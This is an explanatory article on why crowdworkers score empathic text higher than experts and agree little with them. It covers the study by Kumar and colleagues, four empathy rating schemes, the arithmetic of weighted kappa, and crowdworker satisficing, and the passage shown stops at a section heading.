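# Why crowdworkers and experts rate empathy differently

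## What is rated, who rates it, and how agreement is measured

Empathic communication is wording that acknowledges and responds to another person's feelings and experience. Researchers who study it, and developers who want chatbots to be good at it, need scores for many messages. They often get these scores from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Upwork, usually with little or no training in what they rate. They can instead use expert raters, who have training in supportive communication, counselling or clinical work.

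*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how crowdworkers, experts and large language models rated 200 text conversations. The crowdworkers mostly gave higher scores than the experts and agreed little with them about which conversations were better. The researchers speculated that crowdworkers may put in less effort, judge what a writer seems to have meant instead of what the writer wrote, and score generously because generosity looks good. The study did not test these explanations.

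An exchange in that study's supplement shows how the scores can differ. A person writes that they lost their job that day, that it feels like a punch to the gut, and that they are scared and overwhelmed, especially at 52. The supporter answers that 52 is surely still young and that the person can do anything they put their mind to, then asks whether they have looked at unemployment yet.

On an empathy scale from 1 to 5, one rater might give that reply a 4 because the supporter is friendly, offers hope and raises a practical next step, which is more than most strangers would do. Another might give it a 2 because the person said they were frightened and the reply doesn't mention fear. "Still young" comes close to telling them they have no reason to be afraid, and the question about unemployment changes the subject to paperwork. Kumar and colleagues side with the low scorer, and their suggested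 reply acknowledges the blow first, then asks what scares the person most about what comes next. Still, the high scorer hasn't misread the reply, and some people in that position would welcome the encouragement. The two raters disagree about what the score should measure.

### Feeling, wording and effect

People use the word "empathy" for what the writer feels, what the words express, and what the recipient perceives. The supporter in the example may have felt anguish for a stranger but typed something clumsy, and a tired employee can paste in a well-worded line without feeling anything. Either message might or might not comfort the recipient.

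An annotator working from a transcript can observe only the words, not the writer's feelings. The annotator can't observe the recipient's reaction either unless the recipient replies, and even a reply is weak evidence because people thank each other out of politeness.

The available measurements suggest that the empathy a person feels, the empathy their partner perceives and the empathy a third party rates are only weakly related, so a rater can't infer one from another. For *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) had 75 Mechanical Turk workers hold 500 paired text conversations about news stories of other people's misfortunes. Before talking, each worker filled in a questionnaire about the empathy they felt. Afterwards, each rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7, and crowdworkers then rated the conversations turn by turn as third parties. The empathy people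 reported feeling correlated with the empathy their partners perceived at only 0.125 for the person who opened the conversation and 0.35 for the other, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The third-party ratings correlated with the partners' perceptions at 0.13 and had no significant correlation with the empathy people reported feeling.

Those numbers probably exaggerate the separation, partly because the feeling was for the people in the news story, while the partner was judging empathy in the conversation. The third-party raters also agreed weakly among themselves about empathy (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for any number of raters, was 0.274), and that noise lowers every correlation that uses their ratings.

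A later experiment comes closer to the ordinary case of one person comforting another. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people how empathic they were, then had each of them support a partner through three text conversations about a bereavement, a lost job or a similar trouble. Self-described empathy was unrelated to how empathically people wrote. This study also has limits. A language model played the partner, another scored the messages, and a person's general disposition differs from what they feel in a given minute. But the result agrees with that of the news-story study, which had a different design.

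Perceived empathy also depends partly on what recipients believe about the writer. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers labelled each one "human" or "AI" at random. Participants rated the replies labelled "human" as more empathic. Because the labels were random, the wording was, on average, equally good in both groups, so even a close reading of the transcripts would not reveal this effect.

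### Four rating schemes

Kumar and colleagues used four published or newly built sets of questions. Each question covers one of 21 sub-components, which are aspects of empathic communication that raters score separately.

| Scheme | What the rater reads | Sub-components | Scale | Usual raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | A short chat in which one crowdworker describes an emotional event to another | Empathy, relevance, fluency | 1 to 5 | Crowdworkers, two per conversation |
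| EPITOME | One post from an online mental-health forum and one reply | Emotional reactions, interpretations, explorations | 0 to 2 | Upwork freelancers, one per reply |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and one written reply | Understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for, seen, emotional support, practical advice, effort | 1 to 7 | Crowdworkers, two to four per reply |
| Lend an Ear | A four-minute chat with a language model that plays someone with a problem at work | Validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding, advice giving, self-oriented, dismissing emotions | 1 to 5 | Prolific workers, two to eleven per conversation |

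Empathetic Dialogues is the oldest and coarsest. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced its three questions to compare the replies of dialogue models. Only one is about empathy: whether the responses showed understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience. The other two cover whether the reply was on topic and whether the language was clear. The job-loss reply would do very well on both, but its empathy score would depend entirely on how much the rater takes "understanding" to include.

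EPITOME gives the rater more to hold on to. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed it with clinical psychologists and defined each level with examples, all of them replies to someone about to have an anxiety attack:

- An emotional reaction is weak if the supporter only hints at warmth or concern ("Everything will be fine") and strong if the supporter states the feeling ("I feel really sad for you").
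- An interpretation is weak if the supporter merely claims to understand, and strong if the supporter names the feeling or experience ("This must be terrifying").
- An exploration is weak if it is generic ("What happened?") and strong if it is specific ("Are you feeling alone right now?").

A reply that only gives advice scores 0. Annotators also had to highlight the words that justified each score, so other people can check what it was based on. By these definitions, the job-loss reply probably scores 0 for the other two and 1 for emotional reactions, because "52 is still young" is the same sort of remark as "Everything will be fine".

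The Perceived Empathy questions come from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024). In that study, 501 Prolific participants recorded a complicated personal situation, and either another participant or an AI chatbot wrote back. Kumar and colleagues kept only the human replies. Unlike the other datasets, this one includes ratings by the people who received the replies. Third parties then estimated how much the reply would make the recipient feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. They also rated how much emotional support and how much practical support the responder gave, and how much effort the responder put into writing the reply.

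Lend an Ear, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, is the only one of the four with questions about doing harm. Three of its questions are supportive items, on which a high score means more empathy: validating the partner's emotions, encouraging them to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding. The other three are unsupportive items, on which a high score means less empathy: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the partner's emotions. The split follows earlier research on which kinds of reply make people feel heard and which are counterproductive. It also helps researchers distinguish raters who want to be kind to the supporter from raters who simply favour the top of every scale, because the first group has to score the unsupportive items low, while the second will score all six items high.

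The schemes define good support somewhat differently. The supporter's question about unemployment would raise the practical-advice score under Perceived Empathy, add nothing under EPITOME, and probably count against the reply under Lend an Ear. EPITOME gives describing one's own anxiety attacks to a person in a panic as an example of a strong interpretation, but a Lend an Ear rater could reasonably mark the same sentence as self-oriented. So even a careful, unbiased rater can have an idea of empathy that matches one scheme and conflicts with another.

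### Reading the words or guessing at a mind

A rater can answer some of the 21 questions by pointing to the text, such as whether the supporter asked questions, paraphrased, gave advice or started talking about themselves. Most of the questions in Lend an Ear are of this kind, as are the explorations question in EPITOME and the fluency question in Empathetic Dialogues.

Other questions can't be settled that way. Six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions require raters to predict how a stranger would feel after reading the reply. The effort question requires them to guess how hard the writer tried. *EmpHi* (2022), a paper about a dialogue model of that name, shows that the same label can cover different questions. Its raters scored the same three qualities as in Empathetic Dialogues, also from 1 to 5, but for empathy they had to say whether the listener could imagine being in the speaker's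 situation, for which the reply is indirect evidence.

Several items fall in between. EPITOME's question on emotional reactions mentions the responder's feelings, but the answer options depend on whether the reply states those feelings or only hints at them, so the rater still has to judge the text. In Lend an Ear, the wording of a reply isn't always enough to rate the items on validating and dismissing emotions. For example, the rater has to decide whether "52 is still young" comforts or belittles, and can't tell from the sentence alone.

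Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can observe intentions in a transcript, so any question about them invites guesswork. Their own experts still agreed fairly closely on the effort question, perhaps because they all took a long, detailed reply as a sign of effort. Raters can agree on a wrong guess, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

### Piece rates and spot checks

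On Mechanical Turk, a researcher posts a task at a fixed price, workers who meet the entry conditions accept it, and the researcher pays them after approving the result. Omitaomu and colleagues paid $1 for a conversation of at least 15 turns, plus a bonus of $1.50 or $2 depending on its length. The average conversation took half an hour, so a worker who earned the bonus made about $5 to $6 an hour. For the turn-by-turn ratings, they paid $0.25 to rate one quality, such as empathy, through a whole conversation, and added $0.75 for good work. Three quarters of the possible pay for rating therefore depended on the researchers' judgment of the work.

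They also screened workers with a first task. Of the 110 who did it, only the 92 who completed the survey properly and wrote a sensible essay could go on. The team then read through the conversations by hand. Rashkin and colleagues, whose dataset came from 810 Mechanical Turk workers, checked random samples from the busiest ones because a small number of people produced much of the data. The median worker held 8 conversations, while the average was 61. They eventually capped the most active workers at 100. Sharma and colleagues recruited on Upwork, which is closer to ordinary freelancing. They trained people by phone, dropped two after a trial batch of 20 posts, and spot-checked the rest.

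Checks like these catch people who click at random, paste in nonsense or wander off task. They are much worse at catching a conscientious worker who interprets "validate" broadly. To identify that worker, a researcher needs a trusted score for the same message, and for empathy that score is also someone's judgment.

Kumar and colleagues took their expert ratings from three of the paper's own authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. After a short briefing, each expert answered every scheme's questions for 50 conversations, giving 1,050 ratings per expert, using the same questions and scales as the crowdworkers. The experts did not do the rounds of joint practice that communication researchers normally require of coders, so Kumar and colleagues note that their agreement with one another is likely to be lower than trained coders could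 reach. To compare the experts with the crowd, the researchers used the median of the three expert ratings and the mean of the available crowd ratings.

### Weighted kappa

Counting how often two raters give the same score is a poor way to measure agreement. It treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, and two raters who both give mostly 4s will often match by chance. Weighted kappa corrects for both problems. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The quadratic version, which Kumar and colleagues use, penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

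Call the expert score for a conversation x and the crowd score y. The observed disagreement is the average of (x − y)² over all the conversations. A little algebra turns that average into

var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))² − 2 cov(x, y)

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a set of scores spreads, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two sets rise and fall together. For the chance level, pair each expert score with the crowd score of a randomly chosen conversation. Nothing links the two scores any more, so the covariance term drops out and the rest stays as it was. Kappa is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the chance disagreement, which simplifies to

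κ = 2 cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

The numerator of kappa includes only the covariance between the two groups' scores, while the denominator also includes the squared difference between their averages. If one group consistently scores higher, kappa falls even when both groups rank the conversations in the same order. Rating inflation means that one group of raters gives the same texts a higher average score than a reference group does.

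Some invented cases show the size of the effect. In these cases, both groups have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 point, so the covariance equals the correlation.

| Correlation | Difference between averages | Calculation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 point | 2 / (1 + 1 + 1) | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | none | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) | 0.33 |
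| 1.0 | 2 points | 2 / (1 + 1 + 4) | 0.33 |

In the top row, the crowd ranks the conversations in the same order as the experts but scores each one a point higher, which reduces agreement by a third. In the second row, the crowd's scores match the experts' on average but often differ on individual conversations. In the third row, the crowd's scores are both inflated and scattered.

Kappa also depends on the spread of the scores. If the correlation stays perfect and the inflation stays at one point, halving both standard deviations to 0.5 lowers kappa from 0.67 to 0.33. The spread can easily be this small on a question about something few supporters do, since nearly every conversation then gets much the same score. Comparing kappas between questions therefore requires caution, and comparing them between schemes with scales of different lengths requires even more.

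Low agreement can therefore come from inflation, scatter or both, and kappa alone doesn't show which. The bottom two rows of the table both have a kappa of 0.33. In one, the crowd ranks the messages exactly as the experts do but scores each one two points higher, so subtracting two points from every score would make the ratings match. In the other, the crowd's scores average one point too high, but subtracting that point raises kappa only to 0.50 because the crowd and the experts still disagree about which messages are better. Telling such cases apart requires looking at the averages and the correlation separately.

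## How large the gap is

On a typical question in the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with experts at a weighted kappa of 0.33, while two experts, who teach and study the subject for a living, agreed with each other at 0.58. Crowdworkers and experts therefore disagreed two thirds as much as they would have if their scores had been shuffled, compared with about two fifths for two experts. The crowdworkers also gave a higher average score than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components.

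These figures come from the preprint of June 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026.

### The conversations and the crowd

The researchers drew 50 conversations from each of the four datasets. They kept only Empathetic Dialogues conversations that began with an unhappy feeling, such as fear, guilt or embarrassment. For EPITOME, they sampled from only the 3,081 Reddit exchanges, because the rest are available only on request from TalkLife, which runs the other forum. The troubles ranged from awkward social moments and money worries to self-harm and discrimination, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

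The researchers picked 50 of the 150 Lend an Ear conversations at random. The other three datasets already had the crowd scores under examination, and the researchers used these to choose 10 conversations from the top quarter, 10 from the bottom quarter and 30 from the middle half of each dataset. A random draw would have taken 12 or 13 from each outer quarter and 25 from the middle half, so this sample is close to random, with slightly fewer conversations from the extremes. That narrows the spread of scores, which lowers kappa slightly. It should hardly change the averages, because the top and bottom quarters are underrepresented by about the same number.

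Although the project involved what Northwestern University calls "hundreds of laypeople", very few of them rated any one conversation. Even in Lend an Ear, where as many as eleven people rated a conversation, the median was three. The crowd gave 2,844 ratings for 1,050 combinations of conversation and question, an average of 2.7 per combination. The three experts gave 3,150, or exactly 3 per combination. The study therefore compares two small panels or, in EPITOME, a panel of experts with a single freelancer. It can't show how a panel of fifty crowdworkers would have done.

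### Agreement, question by question

The middle column below gives the median agreement across the three pairs of experts for each sub-component. The right-hand column gives the agreement between the crowd's mean score and the experts' median score.

| Scheme | Sub-component | Two experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Empathy | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| | Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 |
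| | Fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| | Explorations | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| | Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Perceived Empathy | Understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Validated | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| | Affirmed | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| | Accepted | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| | Cared for | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| | Seen | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| | Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| | Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
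| | Effort | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Lend an Ear | Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| | Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| | Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| | Advice giving | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| | Self-oriented | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| | Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The preprint is inconsistent about the crowd's figure. Kumar and colleagues give a median of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.63 in the results section, but a median of 0.20 in the discussion. The values in their table, listed above, have a median of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.70. The 0.63 may be a copying error, since the table's last column gives 0.63 as the agreement between the crowd and a language model on the question where the crowd's figure is 0.70. The 0.20 is harder to explain, though the median would have been 0.20 if two of the higher values had been 0.20 or less in an earlier draft. The median to quote is 0.33, since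 the table supports it.

Nine sub-components are at 0.20 or below, twelve are at 0.32 or above, and none fall in between. Six of the lower nine are the Perceived Empathy questions that require a rater to predict how a stranger would feel on reading the reply. The other three are the single broad empathy question in Empathetic Dialogues and the Lend an Ear questions on understanding and dismissal. The higher twelve include most of the questions that a rater can answer by checking the text, such as whether the supporter asked anything, gave advice or started talking about themselves.

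The six prediction questions, where the crowd did badly, were not unusually hard for the experts, who agreed with each other at 0.55 to 0.65, close to their median for all 21 questions. The experts agreed least on fluency and interpretations, where the crowd's agreement with them was higher than their usual agreement with each other. Across all 21 questions, the correlation between how well the experts agreed with each other and how well the crowd agreed with them was only 0.17. If crowdworkers were just noisier experts, that correlation should be high, because the same questions would be easy or hard for everyone.

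The crowd matched or beat the typical pair of experts on four sub-components: relevance, fluency, emotional reactions and interpretations. Part of this is an artefact of the comparison, because the crowd had to match the median of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's score, while each expert in the middle column had to match another individual expert. This gave the crowd a small advantage on every sub-component, but it still fell short on the other 17.

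Averaging the values within each scheme shows where the gap lies.

| Scheme | Median length of a conversation | Two experts, average | Crowd and experts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 75 words | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | 72 words | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Perceived Empathy | 226 words | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Lend an Ear | 385 words | 0.55 | 0.29 |

(Kumar and colleagues print lower expert averages for the first two schemes, 0.41 and 0.46, but those match the first pair of experts alone.)

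Nearly all of the shortfall is in Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. It almost disappears in EPITOME, where the crowd's good results on emotional reactions and interpretations offset a clear deficit on explorations. Possible reasons include EPITOME's short texts, three-point scale and worked examples for each level, and the training its freelancers received, which lasted up to an hour and included feedback on 100 annotations. The datasets differ in all these ways at once, as well as in year and platform, so nobody can tell from these averages which difference matters.

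Crowdworkers can agree with each other and still differ from experts. When Sharma and colleagues built EPITOME, pairs of their eight freelancers agreed at an average kappa of 0.69 on the posts they both rated, higher than the roughly 0.60 that earlier researchers had reported for empathy in face-to-face therapy. Comparing 0.69 with 0.53 suggests that the freelancers had a common standard that the experts only partly shared, but the comparison is loose because the posts were different and the kappas may not be weighted in the same way.

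Kellogg Insight's popular account of the study, *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), describes the amateurs' ratings as "all over the map" and presents this as a prediction that the researchers confirmed. The ratings may well have been scattered, but Kumar and colleagues measured how far the crowd was from the experts and published no figure for how far crowdworkers were from one another. They could not have calculated one for EPITOME, because their sample had only one crowd rating per reply.

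Each of these kappas is imprecise because it is based on only 50 conversations. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.33 across 50 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.56. A single row of the long table therefore deserves little weight, and a difference of a few hundredths deserves none. Even so, the crowd's agreement with the experts was statistically distinguishable from chance on 19 of the 21 questions, all except "seen" and "dismissing emotions".

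### How much higher the crowd scored

Crowdworkers' higher averages on 18 sub-components show that they inflated their scores, but not by how much. Kumar and colleagues plot the crowd and expert scores but report neither the average difference in points nor the correlation between the two, so readers have to infer how much of the low agreement is due to inflation and how much to scatter.

The kappa formula gives a rough idea of the gap's size. Suppose the crowd's scores had the same spread as the experts' and a correlation of 0.58 with them, about the same as between two experts. For inflation alone to lower kappa to 0.33, the crowd would have to score messages 1.2 standard deviations higher than the experts on average. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is more than a full point per message, which is large but not implausible.

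By the same calculation, the crowd would have to inflate its scores by 2.2 standard deviations on the "validated" question, where the experts agreed at 0.65 and the crowd at 0.19. Nearly every crowd score would then be above the experts' average. That is possible on a seven-point scale if the crowd hardly used the lower half, but it seems more likely that the crowd also ranked the replies differently. Subtracting a constant from the crowd's scores probably wouldn't correct them.

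The text gives one direct measure of the gap. On EPITOME's interpretations question, crowdworkers found strong communication of understanding in 50% of the replies (25), while experts found it in 20% (10). "Strong" is the top mark on the scale.

The preprint's text doesn't list the three sub-components on which the crowd's average was not higher. Which three they are matters because Lend an Ear has exactly three unsupportive items, on which a high score counts against the supporter. If those are the exceptions, the crowd was consistently generous to the supporters. If any of them is among the other 18, the crowd saw more of that fault than the experts did. Raters would produce that pattern if they favoured the upper end of any scale, or if they noticed a little of everything in every message. The researchers call the result "empathy inflation", which fits the first case much better than the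 second.

Comparing the crowd's mean with the experts' median may also have added a little to the difference. If two raters score a reply 1 and a third scores it 4, the median is 1 and the mean is 2, so crowdworkers and experts who gave these same scores would appear to be a point apart. The mean is higher than the median whenever most raters choose the lowest score and a few don't, which is common for rare behaviour. The effect is reversed near the top of the scale. To the extent that the count of 18 compares means with medians, the arithmetic could explain some of the smaller differences. It can't account for much on EPITOME, where the crowd's mean is one person's score.

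The 21 questions are also far from independent, so the crowd's higher scores on 18 of them are weaker evidence than 18 or more heads in 21 coin tosses, which would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Kumar and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor for each question, which measures how well a rater's answers to the other questions in a scheme predict the answer to that one. A factor of 10 means that the other answers account for 90% of the variation. Among the experts, it exceeded 10 for all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. Someone who scores a reply high on "accepted" will almost certainly score it high on "affirmed" and "seen". The direction of the result is still convincing, since the crowd's scores tended to be higher in all four schemes, but the evidence is closer to four or eight observations than to 21.

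### Dismissive replies that crowdworkers read as kind

Averages can't show whether a crowdworker saw slightly more warmth than an expert or read the reply in a completely different way. For Lend an Ear, Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at conversations in which the experts' median score marked the replies as dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker had read the same replies as validating the person's emotions or demonstrating understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

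The "at least one" criterion is fairly easy to meet when several people rate each conversation. With three crowdworkers, the typical number, the rate would be 48% if each independently had about a one-in-five chance of reading a dismissive reply as kind. But there were also three experts, and none of them did this, so the number of raters doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers don't give the cut-off at which a reply counted as dismissive, but it was probably low. A share that rounds to 48% requires at least 21 conversations, so the experts must have put at least 21 of the 50 in this category. It's hard to believe that two fifths of people who had agreed to be supportive were flatly dismissive. Many of these replies were presumably a little dismissive, and a reply can dismiss a feeling in one line and acknowledge it in the next. Some of the apparent reversals may have occurred because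 two raters focused on different lines.

In the example the researchers give, though, the raters were looking at the same sentence. A supporter had written, "Yea, we all wish things were different...". The experts took this as dismissing emotions, because it turns one person's trouble into something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed, but a second marked it as validating emotions, a third as demonstrating understanding and a fourth as encouraging elaboration.

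The second and third readings are understandable, because "we all" can be an offer of company, and between friends it often is. The fourth is hard to defend, because the quoted words contain no question or invitation to go on. The experts found no encouragement to elaborate and no demonstration of understanding anywhere in the conversation. The crowd scored encouragement at 2 ("slightly") and understanding at 3 ("somewhat"). The four people behind the 3 disagreed about what the supporter had done, although the score itself looks like a mild and reasonable difference from the experts' 1.

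The disagreement is milder in a second example, from EPITOME. Someone lonely had posted on Reddit, and the reply included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts and the crowdworker all called this an exploration but disagreed about how strong it was. The experts rated it weak because it was superficial and left the work of support to the lonely person and whoever they might know. The crowdworker gave it the highest rating.

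The experts and the crowdworker also all found some interpretation in the reply, which the experts again rated weak and the crowdworker strong, but they highlighted different words. The experts chose "Being alone is difficult", which paraphrases what the person had said. The crowdworker chose "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the supporter. That may be a sensible choice, because EPITOME counts a supporter's similar experience as a strong interpretation. The experts may have been applying a stricter definition of understanding than EPITOME's.

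One expert selected the material for these comparisons by reading both groups' explanations and noting likely reasons for the differences. All three experts then discussed five conversations in depth. The examples therefore show how the experts saw the disagreements, but not how common each kind was.

### Whether the experts' agreement is an artefact

All three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. They might have agreed because they shared a school of thought, in which case 0.58 would overstate how much experts in general agree and make the gap look wider than it is. Their ratings give partial evidence against this. The three pairs agreed about equally, averaging 0.54, 0.55 and 0.59 over the 21 questions. At most one pair was a teacher and a trainee, so that pair should have stood out if their bond had produced the agreement. The experts also agreed no better on Lend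 an Ear, which their own team devised, than on EPITOME, and they agreed less on it than on Perceived Empathy.

The three experts may still share a wider outlook, since they all come from the academic study of supportive communication. A panel of hospice nurses or crisis-line volunteers might agree just as closely on different scores. Three people are also too few to represent a profession. In the Perceived Empathy data, the recipients' own ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts', so it would be premature to call every difference an error by the crowd.

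The crowd ratings come from datasets from 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2025, whose raters were on several platforms. The Lend an Ear raters saw an example for each sub-component, while the original paper on Empathetic Dialogues doesn't describe any training. The experts did all their ratings for one study, after one briefing. They answered the same questions as the crowd but under different conditions, and the study can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of being co-authors, who have good reason to take care. The study's LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate text) came closer to the experts than the crowd did on 18 of the 21 sub-components, but the crowd came closer on relevance, fluency and emotional reactions.

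The result may not reflect a general inability to recognise empathy. In a later experiment by the same group on practising with a language model, Kumar and colleagues found that participants reliably identified replies that met expert criteria as the more empathic ones. This suggests a less severe problem than Matthew Groh, the earlier study's senior author, described when he told Northwestern University that people who haven't practised empathic communication "won't be able to truly recognize it in conversations".

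The two findings are compatible if lay people can tell a clearly good reply from a poorer one but have trouble scoring ordinary replies one at a time. Earlier research on comforting found that most people write messages of middling empathy, and all the supporters in the 200 conversations were ordinary people. Lay raters and experts therefore both had to make fine distinctions among middling messages, and the experts did so more consistently.

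### Explanations without a test

In their discussion, Kumar and colleagues introduce the explanations based on effort and perceived intention with "we speculate". They suggest the third, social desirability bias (answering in a way that makes oneself look good), more narrowly, as a reason why recipients and crowdworkers both gave high scores. They add that people who seldom write highly empathic messages may not recognise one when they see it. This explanation is about skill and doesn't assume that raters were lazy or kind.

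In their results section, they write less cautiously that attention to perceived intent "likely contributes" to the inflated ratings, but the evidence there is no stronger. They didn't pay some crowdworkers more or slow them down, tell one group to ignore intentions and another to consider them, or vary who would see the scores. The experts differed from the crowd in training, motivation, working conditions and probably in their idea of what empathy is, all at the same time. Any of these differences could produce higher scores and weaker agreement.

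## Limited attention and effort

Kumar and colleagues suggest in one sentence that crowdworkers and experts may have put in different amounts of effort. This is plausible because the experts were scoring conversations for their own paper, while the crowdworkers were outsiders doing small, low-paid tasks. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites research from 2016 and 2018 which found that average pay on Mechanical Turk was $2 to $5 an hour, and that only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

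Crowdworkers who are paid a fixed price per task earn more per hour by working faster. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, offered workers $0.20 to read a story of up to 150 words and answer four questions about it. English teachers averaged 70 seconds per story on the same task, a pace that would earn a worker about $10 an hour. One worker's median time was 13 seconds, which would earn about $55 an hour. Researchers can refuse to pay for bad work but seldom do, and Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

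Instructions are the easiest part of a task to skip. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, write that people doing microtasks "won't read long complex annotation guidelines". Their task was labelling relations between medical terms in sentences, and they assume this about annotators without reading times to support it. Kumar and colleagues cite them for the claim that crowdworkers don't read detailed guidelines, so the guidelines don't make them more reliable. That blurs the original argument, because Aroyo and Welty think precise guidelines do remove disagreement, but only by pushing annotators into choices they may not believe in, which raises agreement without improving the labels.

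Skimming the guidelines probably explains little of the difference between crowdworkers' and experts' empathy ratings. Both groups answered the same short questions, and crowdworkers came closest to the experts on EPITOME, which has the most elaborate definitions of the four schemes.

The conversation takes longer to read than most of the instructions. A typical conversation in Lend an Ear has 385 words, which take more than a minute and a half to read at an ordinary speed. A worker who reads only the opening and the last reply can miss the line where the supporter dismissed a feeling, and may then rely on other cues, such as how well-meaning the supporter seems. The rating questions come last, with as many as nine about a single reply, and a worker in a hurry can answer them all from one overall impression.

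Crowdworkers can read carefully even when pay is low. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the crowd's pooled answers were about as accurate as those of medical experts (0.81 against 0.79). The experts sometimes marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even though the sentence didn't express it, while the crowd read more literally.

### Satisficing

Researchers call saving effort this way satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. In his account, a careful respondent works out what the question means, gathers the relevant information, forms a judgment and matches it to one of the available answers. Some respondents rush through all of these steps and take the first acceptable answer. Others skip the gathering and judging and pick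 an answer that will look reasonable. Krosnick expected both shortcuts to be more common when the task is hard, when the respondent finds such tasks difficult and when the respondent has little reason to care.

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the Cognitive-Biases-in-Crowdsourcing Checklist*, define satisficing in crowdwork more bluntly, as doing the minimum the task requires in order to save time or resources. In empathy ratings it could take several forms:

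- **Random answers.** The worker clicks anywhere on the scale.
- **Midpoint answers.** The worker gives a 3 out of 5, which commits them to nothing and seldom looks wrong.
- **The same answer to every item.** The worker picks one number and repeats it down the page.
- **Agreeing by default.** The worker says yes to whatever the question suggests. Krosnick had in mind statements to agree or disagree with. The empathy schemes mostly ask "to what extent" the supporter did something, so the equivalent is to assume that the supporter did a fair amount of it.

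Researchers can't always recognise these habits in the data. A worker who gives one reply a 5 on "understood", "validated", "affirmed", "accepted", "cared for" and "seen" may not have read it, but the experts' answers to those questions also overlapped heavily. Lend an Ear includes unsupportive items, which would expose a worker who gave every item the same score.

### What careless answers do to the scores

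Suppose that careful raters would give an item an average of m on a scale from 1 to 5, and that a share r of the answers is random. Random answers average 3, so the average that the researcher sees is

(1 − r) × m + r × 3 = m + r × (3 − m)

Random answers therefore pull every average towards the middle of the scale, and midpoint answers have exactly the same effect. A worker who agrees by default and always gives a 4 pulls the average towards 4 instead. The table shows these effects when 20% of the answers are careless.

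| Careful average | With 20% random or midpoint answers | With 20% default answers of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Random answering inflates only items whose true average is below the midpoint, and not by much. Even an item on which every conversation deserved a 1 would rise only to 1.4. Default agreement raises any item with an average below 4, whether supportive or unsupportive, so a supporter would get extra credit for validating emotions and extra blame for giving unsolicited advice. Workers who give every item the same answer can produce either effect, depending on which number they pick.

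Random answers do much more damage to agreement. Imagine a crowdworker who, when attentive, agrees with the experts at a weighted kappa of 0.58, as well as two experts agree with each other. Let the careful average be 2.0 and the standard deviation of the careful scores 1 point. Putting the random answers into the formula for kappa gives

κ = 0.58 × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

If 20% of answers are random, kappa falls to 0.39. If a little over a quarter are random, it falls to 0.33, the crowd's median in the study by Kumar and colleagues, while the average score rises only from 2.0 to about 2.3. The real share of random answers would have to be larger, because most of the crowd scores are averages over several people, and averaging cancels some of the noise. Still, random answering could explain much of the poor agreement but very little of the inflation in scores.

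Random clicking also cannot explain why EPITOME's freelancers gave half of the replies the top mark for interpretations, because random clicks on the three-point scale would have given only about a third of the replies that mark. Default agreement or a sincere belief that the replies were good could explain the higher scores.

### Reading times on Mechanical Turk

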